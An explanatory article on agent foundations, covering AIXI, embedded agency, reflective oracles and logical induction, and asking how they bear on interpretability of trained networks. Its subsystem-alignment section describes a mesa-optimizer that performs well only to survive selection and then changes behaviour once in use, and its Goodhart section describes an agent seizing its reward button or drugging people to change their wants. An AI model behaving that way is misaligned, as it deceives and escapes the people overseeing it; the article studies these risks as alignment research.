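# Embedded Agency, Logical Induction and the Interpretability of AI Systems

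## What agent foundations and interpretability study

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, beliefs, decisions and goals are. It is meant to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. Researchers in the field mostly prove theorems about idealised reasoners, many of which nobody could build. Interpretability researchers measure the internals of trained neural networks to find out how the networks produce their outputs. Both groups want to know what a capable AI system represents and aims at before it does any harm, but they disagree about how useful their work is to each other.

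### The standard picture of a rational agent

Agent foundations starts from expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. An agent has probabilities, which measure how confident it is of each possible state of the world, and utilities, which measure how much it prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

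$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The rational choice is the act with the highest expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A utility function therefore has to capture more than a ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes affect the choice.

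John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers could come from. They considered an agent that can compare any two lotteries, has transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and meets two further conditions on how it treats mixtures of lotteries. For any such agent, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. Philosophers disagree about what this proves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Some take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing down preferences. The disagreement matters for interpretability because, if the second view is right, a system could maximise expected utility perfectly without any part of it representing utility.

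The traditional argument that probabilities should obey the laws of probability uses bets. Suppose someone is 51% confident of a claim and also 51% confident of its denial. She should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1 whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives this example. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose betting rates break the laws of probability is open to one. The converse is also roughly true, in that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the rates obey the laws. Probabilities that are safe in this way are called coherent, meaning that they agree with the laws of logic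 and probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on the subject, *Dutch Book Arguments*, collects many of the argument's weaknesses. The woman with the two tickets could refuse to bet. A generous bookmaker could also reverse the bets and hand her a sure gain, so it is hard to say that the mere possibility of loss is what is wrong with her beliefs. The objection that matters most for agent foundations is that the standard picture makes no allowance for a reasoner who runs out of time to work out logical truths. On the stricter statements of the laws of probability, every logical truth must get probability 1. Someone who gives 0.5 to a theorem because she has not worked it out will sell for 50 cents a ticket that is certain to cost her a dollar. Her beliefs are incoherent, yet being half confident seems a sensible response to not knowing. Nor can she check every such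 sentence, since no mechanical procedure settles in general which sentences are logical truths.

### AIXI, the idealised starting point

Expected utility theory also leaves open where an agent's probabilities come from in a world it knows nothing about. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a complete answer, an ideal agent called AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which introduced AIXI to a wider readership, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. If it knew exactly how the environment responds to every action, it could compare all possible courses of behaviour and pick the best, which, as Hutter remarked, is not difficult in principle.

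AIXI does not know the environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It keeps those programs that fit everything it has seen so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and it goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from 1964. In full, the action at step *k* of a lifetime of *m* steps is

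$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over all programs *q* that, when run on a universal computer *U*, turn the agent's actions into a particular history of observations and rewards, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of *q* in bits. The square bracket contains the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's life, with the sums averaging over what the environment might do and the maxima choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns.

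No computer can run AIXI. Hutter constructed a cut-down version for programs of at most *l* bits and *t* steps, but its computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*, which is out of reach even at 100 bits. He intended AIXI mainly as a proposed definition of the general problem an agent solves. He observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has said exactly what problem a driver solves.

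Hutter described his agent, AIXI, as embedded in an unknown environment, but in the vocabulary now common it is dualistic, meaning that it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compared AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself as an object in it. An embedded agent is part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff, as every human and computer is. Demski and Garrabrant also admired AIXI. They felt that they really understood how a dualistic agent works, and they wanted to understand embedded agents equally well. They divided this project into four connected problems.

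New theory still starts from AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most obvious repair, which is to let the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They tested this in a very simple environment, where the reward is always the bit the agent has just output. For some sequences of actions, the repaired predictor never settles on this rule. However, an adversary picks those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent itself would ever produce such a sequence. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a mostly Google team, took a related route in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. They proved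 that such agents can predict one another consistently. Both groups' theorems concern ideal agents and do not depend on measurements of a trained network.

### The agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Agent foundations gets its name and its list of problems largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has since changed its strategy. Two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), set out its technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals for it, and how to make sure it lets its programmers correct their own mistakes. They listed four topics under "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for research towards agents whose reasoning people understand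 in principle.

The agenda begins with world-models, because AIXI's list of possible environments is no use to an agent that has to find itself inside one of them. The second topic is decision theory, which is included because of cases such as a game against an exact copy of oneself. The copy will make the same choice, but standard causal reasoning treats its choice as independently fixed and so recommends betraying it, which leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated. The third topic, logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows when there isn't enough time to compute it. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will fall into. The fourth topic is self-trust, or "Vingean reflection" after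 the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, and theorems descending from Kurt Gödel's make it hard for the agent to rely instead on the argument that "it reasons as I do, and I reason soundly".

The agenda also covers goals. Someone might want a machine to produce diamond and define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the machine models the world using quantum mechanics, something has to identify the atoms in that model before the goal has meaning. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted agents with no incentive to resist correction. As a small test case, they proposed finding preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but neither causes nor prevents the pressing.

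Soares and Fallenstein argued for doing theory first, partly because testing is not enough. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up the signal of nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. They also pointed to chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued quite intelligently in 1836 that no machine could play. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but practical chess programs approximate this search, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of the ideal for intelligence in general. They admitted that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but argued that this is the wrong order when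 mistakes can kill people.

### Trained networks and what people read from them

Today's AI systems were not developed in Shannon's way. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple fixed operation, and passes on a new list. Activations are the numbers the network computes this way while processing a particular input. For example, a single unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a rule that replaces negative results with zero. Given the inputs 4 and 1, it computes 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1, so its activation is 1. Given 1 and 1, the same weights produce −0.5, so its activation is 0. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights and takes in text converted to numbers.

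Engineers design the layout of the layers and write a training program, which sets those weights. For a language model, the program feeds in a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the program calculates an error that is large if the actual next piece got a low probability. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and goes on to the next stretch, over an enormous quantity of text. Further training usually follows, in which the program strengthens whatever behaviour gets good ratings. The trained network can translate French or add fractions, although no programmer wrote down a method for either. Anyone with the file of weights can follow every multiplication but still lacks a description of the computation in terms a person could use, like Shannon's tree.

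Interpretability researchers try to supply such descriptions. One of their simplest tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents that a sentence is in the past tense. She runs thousands of sentences through it, records the activations *h* at one layer, and looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. Then she tests the probe on sentences she didn't use to fit it. If it classifies them accurately, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form.

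A network may not use a quantity that a probe can read from its activations. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by shifting the activations in the direction the probe found and checking whether the outputs change to match. An elaborate probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. And a probe can only look for a quantity that somebody has already thought of. A researcher who wants to find beliefs or goals must first decide what kind of numerical object a belief or a goal would be, and a theory of agents might help with that.

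### Interpretability, legibility and the question in dispute

Interpretability research examines networks that have already been trained. Legibility is broader, and means how well people can tell from a system's design or internals what it represents, what it aims at and what it will do. An old-fashioned chess program is fairly legible without any probing because its programmer wrote the search and the scoring rule and can point to both, though a hand-written program can lose this legibility if it sprawls. A trained network isn't legible by design in this way, so people have to make it legible after training, if they can.

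*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) takes from Demski a distinction between two uses for a theory of agency. Researchers who want to build a legible system from the ground up need a theory that lets them understand and predict *at least one* advanced AI system of their choosing. Coping with whatever systems other people build is far more demanding, because the theory must work for *every* such system, including ones with incomprehensible internals. Interpretability seems to fall somewhere between the two, since it needs descriptions that fit the networks companies actually train, which are a small subset of all possible agents.

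Not all practitioners see bridging this gap as their job. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he reads mathematics and tries to prove theorems, and that he finds it hard to think of a relevant experiment. He thinks existing models do not yet display the phenomenon he is trying to understand, and he leaves interpreting them to other fields. An anonymous commenter replied that humans and today's models are the only somewhat agent-like things available, and asked why anyone should trust a theory about future machines that does not address either.

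The question is whether a theory of ideal or embedded reasoning helps anyone understand a deployed network, meaning one that the public or paying customers use. Much of the evidence comes from toy networks, which researchers train on small artificial tasks with known answers, and from research models, which are larger and more realistic but exist for study. Success on a toy network may not carry over to a deployed one. If the theory helps, it should do so in a way that people can check, such as by leading researchers to a quantity in the activations that nobody would have looked for otherwise, or by giving a better estimate of a network's behaviour than running it many times and counting the results.

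## Embedded agency and its four problems

Demski and Garrabrant compared AIXI to a video-game player named Alexei. The game turns sequences of button presses into sequences of pictures, so Alexei can treat it as a mathematical function and look for the presses that score best. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one it is.

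Emmy, their embedded agent, lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no function to optimise, because her choice is itself a fact about the world and she will only ever make one. Her mind is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can rewrite herself, for better or worse. She is also made of parts, some of which may work against the others. These differences give rise to four overlapping problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

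Demski and Garrabrant argued that the usual concepts of agency are the wrong ones, and hoped that better concepts would help future developers analyse the internal properties of their systems. They did not predict that AI systems would fail because they were bad at solving the puzzles of embedded agency.

### Decision theory

A dualistic agent works out what each action would lead to and picks the best. An embedded agent that knows its own source code may also be able to work out which action it is going to take. It then has to evaluate the other actions, which it knows it will not take, and ordinary probability gives no answer. The probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A* is a ratio:

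$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't do *A*, this is zero divided by zero.

Agents that use proofs instead of probabilities have a stranger difficulty, which the five-and-ten problem illustrates. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The world is a program *U* that outputs 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent is a program *A* that has access to both source codes and spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

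$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten, because the sensible sentence has *x* = 5 and *y* = 10.

The trouble arises because a conditional in formal logic is true whenever its first half is false. For example, "if Paris is in Japan, then cats can fly" is true. Let *S* be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows.

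1. Suppose there is a proof of *S*.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The first half of *S* is now true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the ten.
4. Therefore, if *S* is provable, *S* is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself, since they depend only on the two programs. They don't yet amount to a proof of *S*, because they show only that *S* would be true if it had a proof. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, fills the gap. It applies to any logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If one can prove in the logic that "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", one can also prove *S*. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is

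$$\Box(\Box S\rightarrow S)\rightarrow\Box S$$

So a proof of *S* does exist, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five. The agent does so because it has proved, without any logical mistake, that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. As a material conditional, this statement is true because the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, since the extra time allows it to find the proof.

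In an online discussion, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a participant objected that an agent hard-coded to look for one particular statement isn't trying to maximise utility at all. The agent described above searches more widely, but Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having it take the ten by default and the five in response to a proof. If the agent instead acted on whichever comparison it proved first, starting with short proofs, it would take the ten, because the sensible proof is very short. But if the world program is harder to predict, even though it behaves the same way, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes, and the agent finds the spurious one first. The five-dollar result therefore depends on the agent's design, but the underlying difficulty is more general, because logic alone does not determine which conditionals about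 actions the agent won't take are sensible.

Adding uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. An agent might also always turn left because it expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and so associates turning right with being broken. It could learn better by occasionally trying every action at moments it cannot predict. But an unpredictable action may have different consequences from a habitual one. Suppose an employer hiring a security guard can read a candidate's source code. The employer might overlook a tiny random chance of theft, but would reject a candidate that steals as a matter of policy.

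The employer example involves another complication, which is that others can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to be honest. If Alice has a Low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. So she does better by following the policy she would have committed to before seeing the card, even when it is Low. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, turns this into a general rule. But the rule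 requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every possible situation, and an embedded agent's earlier self is too small to do so.

For a trained network, the matching questions are whether it internally predicts the results of actions it does not take and, if so, what it bases those predictions on. A later section covers experiments that look for such planning.

### Embedded world-models

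A Bayesian learner starts with a collection of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. Most theorems about such learners assume that the true hypothesis is in the collection, a condition called realizability. Emmy cannot meet this condition in any straightforward way, because a fully detailed hypothesis about her world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy herself.

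Some guarantees hold without realizability. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the learner's total prediction loss, measured in bits, never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than log₂(1/*w*). A hypothesis with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the learner by at most ten bits in total, even if every hypothesis is false. AIXI has this guarantee relative to every computable predictor. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume realizability.

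Without realizability, beliefs may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds drift without limit in both directions, so the learner forever switches between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Infra-Bayesianism, explained in a later section, is an attempt to reason well without assuming realizability.

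Self-reference makes matters worse. A map of an unfinished road can't be accurate if the builders will see it and then choose a route that proves it wrong. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if both players can predict each other. Game theorists avoid the paradox by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. But the players have to be told what to expect of each other, whereas an agent like AIXI is supposed to learn this from experience.

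In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer set a condition for players to learn, which they called having a grain of truth. Each player must give some weight at the start to the strategy that the other will actually use. Adding missing strategies to the collection each player considers possible may not satisfy this condition. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, adding player 1's best strategy to player 2's collection changes player 2's beliefs. Player 2's best strategy may then be one that is missing from player 1's collection, and adding that one can cause the same problem again.

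Small collections of strategies can avoid the loop. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the collection cooperates until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, and then defects for good. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's chosen round, the best reply is another strategy of this kind, so the collection contains its own best replies. A collection containing every strategy that a computer could follow would be much more useful, but if both players predict by running each other's programs, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither program ever finishes.

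Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, break this regress. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally an oracle cannot answer such questions about the machines that consult it, so they need a stronger oracle, whose users need a stronger one still. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that very oracle. Each question names a machine *T*, an input *x* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *T* outputs a particular symbol α with probability greater than *p*. If the true probability is *q*, the answers are

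$$O_\alpha(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q\end{cases}$$

and the oracle may answer at random if *p* equals *q*. (If *T* sometimes runs forever, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible outputs.)

The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output α with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output α, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output α. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs α with probability exactly one half, which is the borderline case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

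Such an oracle lets players reason about each other without simulating each other. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a collection of strategies that includes all computable ones and the best strategies for players whose beliefs range over the collection itself. They proved that some strategies become approximately best replies to one another in any computable game, with probability approaching 1, even if the players don't know the rules at the start. The players use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current weight and acting for a time as if it were true. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had published a solution in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that it did not correctly state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof.

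The strategies are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge on them, though it can never determine how close an approximation is. These players still know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which requires unlimited processing power. Logical inductors, the subject of the next section, drop this requirement.

A world-model also needs concepts, and a better model may not contain the things the agent cared about. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world. People still valued their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms, perhaps because that value was never defined in terms of fundamental physics. Nobody has a good formal account of how high-level and low-level models of the same world fit together. It is also unclear how an agent should connect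 its knowledge of its own thoughts to a physical description of the machine that produces them. Demski and Garrabrant wanted world-models with understandable parts, so the corresponding questions for interpretability are which concepts a network uses to model the world and whether that model includes the network itself.

### Robust delegation

An agent that is too small to model its world in full has good reason to improve itself or build something more capable. For an embedded agent these are almost the same task, because its future self is part of the environment. In both cases it has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee in detail. A driver trusts her future self in this way when she plans a route to an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual turns of the wheel until later.

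Suppose an agent acts only on what it has proved, and wants to build a successor that does the same in the same logic. To approve the successor without checking every future proof, the agent would like to prove □*S* → *S* for every sentence *S*, meaning that if the successor proves *S*, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. If it could prove the formula for "0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1, and its logic would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot prove in general that its own way of reasoning is sound, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

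The agent could give its successor a weaker logic, since a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. *escaping the loebian obstacle*, a LessWrong post, instead starts from the premise that any agent must already believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, or it could not confidently use its own proofs. This seems right as a description of what such an agent takes for granted. But if the agent's designers add that belief to the logic as an axiom, Löb's theorem also applies to the larger logic that results.

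Trusting successors without reason doesn't work either. An agent that does so may put off a task because its future self can do it, and each future self may do the same, so that the task never gets done. Demski and Garrabrant report that the known ways to avoid both problems work only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a good enough result.

A successor that reasons soundly still needs a goal, and its makers usually cannot write down exactly what they want. Instead, they give it a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with the real goal. Such a correlation tends to break down once people use it for control, a pattern called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen.

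The mildest form comes from noise. Suppose the true quality of basketball players is spread around 0, with most players between −2 and 2, and a faulty test adds or subtracts 10 at random. A player who scores 11 almost certainly has a quality of 1, and a player who scores −8 almost certainly has a quality of 2, so picking the higher score selects the worse player. Correcting for the errors requires a reliable model of them, which brings back the problem of realizability.

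Strong optimisation can also push a system into extreme cases where the proxy and the goal are unrelated, even though they matched in every ordinary case. One response is to optimise less, as a "quantilizer" does. It starts from a trusted range of actions in which the proxy is wrong by at most *c* on average, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of them. On average, the proxy then overestimates the chosen action by at most *c*/*f*. If *c* is 0.01, choosing from the top 10% gives a bound of 0.1, while choosing from the top 1% gives a bound of 1. Demski and Garrabrant like this approach but have doubts about it, because someone has to supply the trusted range, there is a constant temptation to make *f* smaller, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

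In the two remaining cases, the proxy fails because someone acts on it. Carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain but doesn't cause it, so carrying one to make it rain won't work. An intelligent agent may also manipulate the proxy deliberately. If AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it does, seizing the button is a better strategy than pleasing the programmers. An agent that judges plans by its current utility function avoids this failure, because tampering with the button doesn't increase utility as that function measures it. But if the utility function refers to what people want, the agent might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

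This matters for trained networks because training also uses a proxy, the score. Researchers need to find out whether a network's internals represent the goal its makers intended or something else that happened to score well.

### Subsystem alignment

Any intelligent system has to consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent, and these parts may need aims. Demski and Garrabrant consider a system in which one part forms beliefs while another chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, the easiest way for it to do well by that measure may be to deceive the first. Similarly, a system that builds houses might have a part that plans stairs, and it would be a mistake to make stairs that part's only aim.

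Designers can guard against such conflicts in the parts they write themselves, but have less control over what a search finds. Writing a program that finds a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system, and engineers now obtain most AI systems through this kind of search. If the search covers a rich enough space of programs, the program it finds may itself be searching for ways to achieve something. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer and the one it finds a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective has to lead to good results in the cases that the base optimizer checks, but it can differ from the base objective everywhere else. If the base optimizer is looking for something that makes pizza, it may find something that enjoys kneading dough. Their example from nature is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced animals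 that want many other things.

A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might perform well only to survive selection, then change its behaviour once it was in use. Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified case to show why testing cannot rule this out. A safe program prints 1 forever, and printing a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length, so no practical amount of testing is enough in the worst case. Averaging over all programs of that length doesn't help, nor does limiting how long each program may compute. However, the result is about arbitrary programs, and training may favour programs that are much easier to judge. They add that the problem would be easy if people could examine the code. For a trained network, this means finding out whether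 it contains a search of its own and what that search is for.

### Recent theorems about embedded universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter call their version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions "joint AIXI." Computing its best action is harder, in the sense used in the theory of computation, than anything the programs it considers can do. Its hypotheses therefore don't include its own behaviour, so the grain-of-truth problem arises even with only one agent in the world.

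Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because they could find no useful guarantee about what such an agent would do. In their test environment, where the reward repeats the action, the adversary can drive the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards to zero, while under ordinary AIXI's model it stays above a fixed positive level. No program could generate the adversary's actions in this case. It is an open question whether their rescaling of the probabilities also restores learning in environments that involve chance. They prefer a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include machines with a reflective oracle, because this agent's hypotheses can include its own behaviour and the approach does not require assuming an adversary.

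Meulemans and colleagues designed agents that revise their beliefs about the universe after their own actions as well as their observations. They proved that an agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge on the truth with probability 1 if its beliefs give the true universe some weight. To show that this condition can hold, they constructed collections of universes that contain the agents themselves. One construction extends the reflective-oracle approach, and the other uses a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself. Planning requires a further assumption, which they call a grain of uncertainty, that every possible history has a positive probability. Without it, the agent might have to divide by zero when it considers an action it doesn't expect to take.

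Agents like this can cooperate with copies of themselves. If an agent is unsure which universe it is in, its choice to cooperate is evidence that it is in one where similar agents cooperate. Its preference for simple hypotheses strengthens the effect, because a universe in which two agents share a program takes less code to describe than one in which they have nothing in common. Meulemans and colleagues chose to treat actions as evidence partly because today's large AI models also predict by conditional probability. They offer their agents as a theoretical model of AI systems that predict both actions and observations.

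According to their results, such agents settle into a state where each does nearly as well as it can, judged by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, because the convergence theorem covers only the histories that occur. An agent that always took the five dollars could correctly predict everything it saw and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the ten. Giving every action a positive probability ensures that the agent has some prediction about taking the ten dollars, but Demski and Garrabrant had already warned that such a prediction need not be reasonable. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to show that agents respond to how similar they actually are rather than how similar they believe they are.

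Reflective AIXI also does little to address robust delegation. Wyeth and Hutter consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has little to gain from building a faster successor.

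## How logical induction works

Agents built on reflective oracles still know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real computer does. A logical inductor models a reasoner without this ability. It assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them day by day in such a way that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and proved that a computer program can satisfy the definition.

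### Uncertainty about logical facts

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising beliefs after a new observation. It doesn't help with logical uncertainty, which comes from a lack of computing time. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π has nothing to observe and only needs to do the calculation.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because it requires every theorem to have probability 1 from the start. This follows from the law that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. For example, let *A* be the claim that 1 + 1 = 2 and *B* the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If *B* is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so *A* implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit too. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

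One fix is to apply the law only after the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*, as in a method the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. But this leaves open what probability the reasoner should assign to *B* before the proof, when it may suspect a connection and needs an estimate.

Hacking also called for a weaker rule against Dutch books that a reasoner could meet without knowing every logical truth, as did Ellery Eells in 1990. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) offers a version that limits the bookmaker's computing power and requires only that the reasoner not lose money indefinitely.

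### Prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence *S* in a formal language has a share worth one dollar if *S* is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives *S* a probability of 0.6 one day, it has to buy or sell shares of *S* at 60 cents that day. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, one for each day, in which every price is a fraction between 0 and 1.

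Garrabrant and colleagues pictured the market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column at a time. Writing the beliefs down separates what the reasoner already thinks from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, for instance, but have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

The bets are judged against a deductive process, which is a growing list of proved sentences. *D*ₙ is the finite list on day *n*, and it includes everything on the earlier lists. In the standard example, *D*ₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters. The list includes no explanation of what the sentences are about. The basic sentences could be replaced by serial numbers, and a new entry might then read "number 92305 or number 19666 is true,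 and number 8517 is false."

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day *n*, it produces a rule that says how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. If the rule says to buy *q*₁ shares of *S*₁, *q*₂ shares of *S*₂ and so on, with negative numbers for sales, the day's trade is

$$T_n=q_1\,(S_1-P_n(S_1))+q_2\,(S_2-P_n(S_2))+\dots$$

Each bracket represents one share minus its price. For example, a trader that buys three shares at 40 cents each and sells two shares of something else at 30 cents each pays $1.20 and receives $0.60, so its cash falls by 60 cents.

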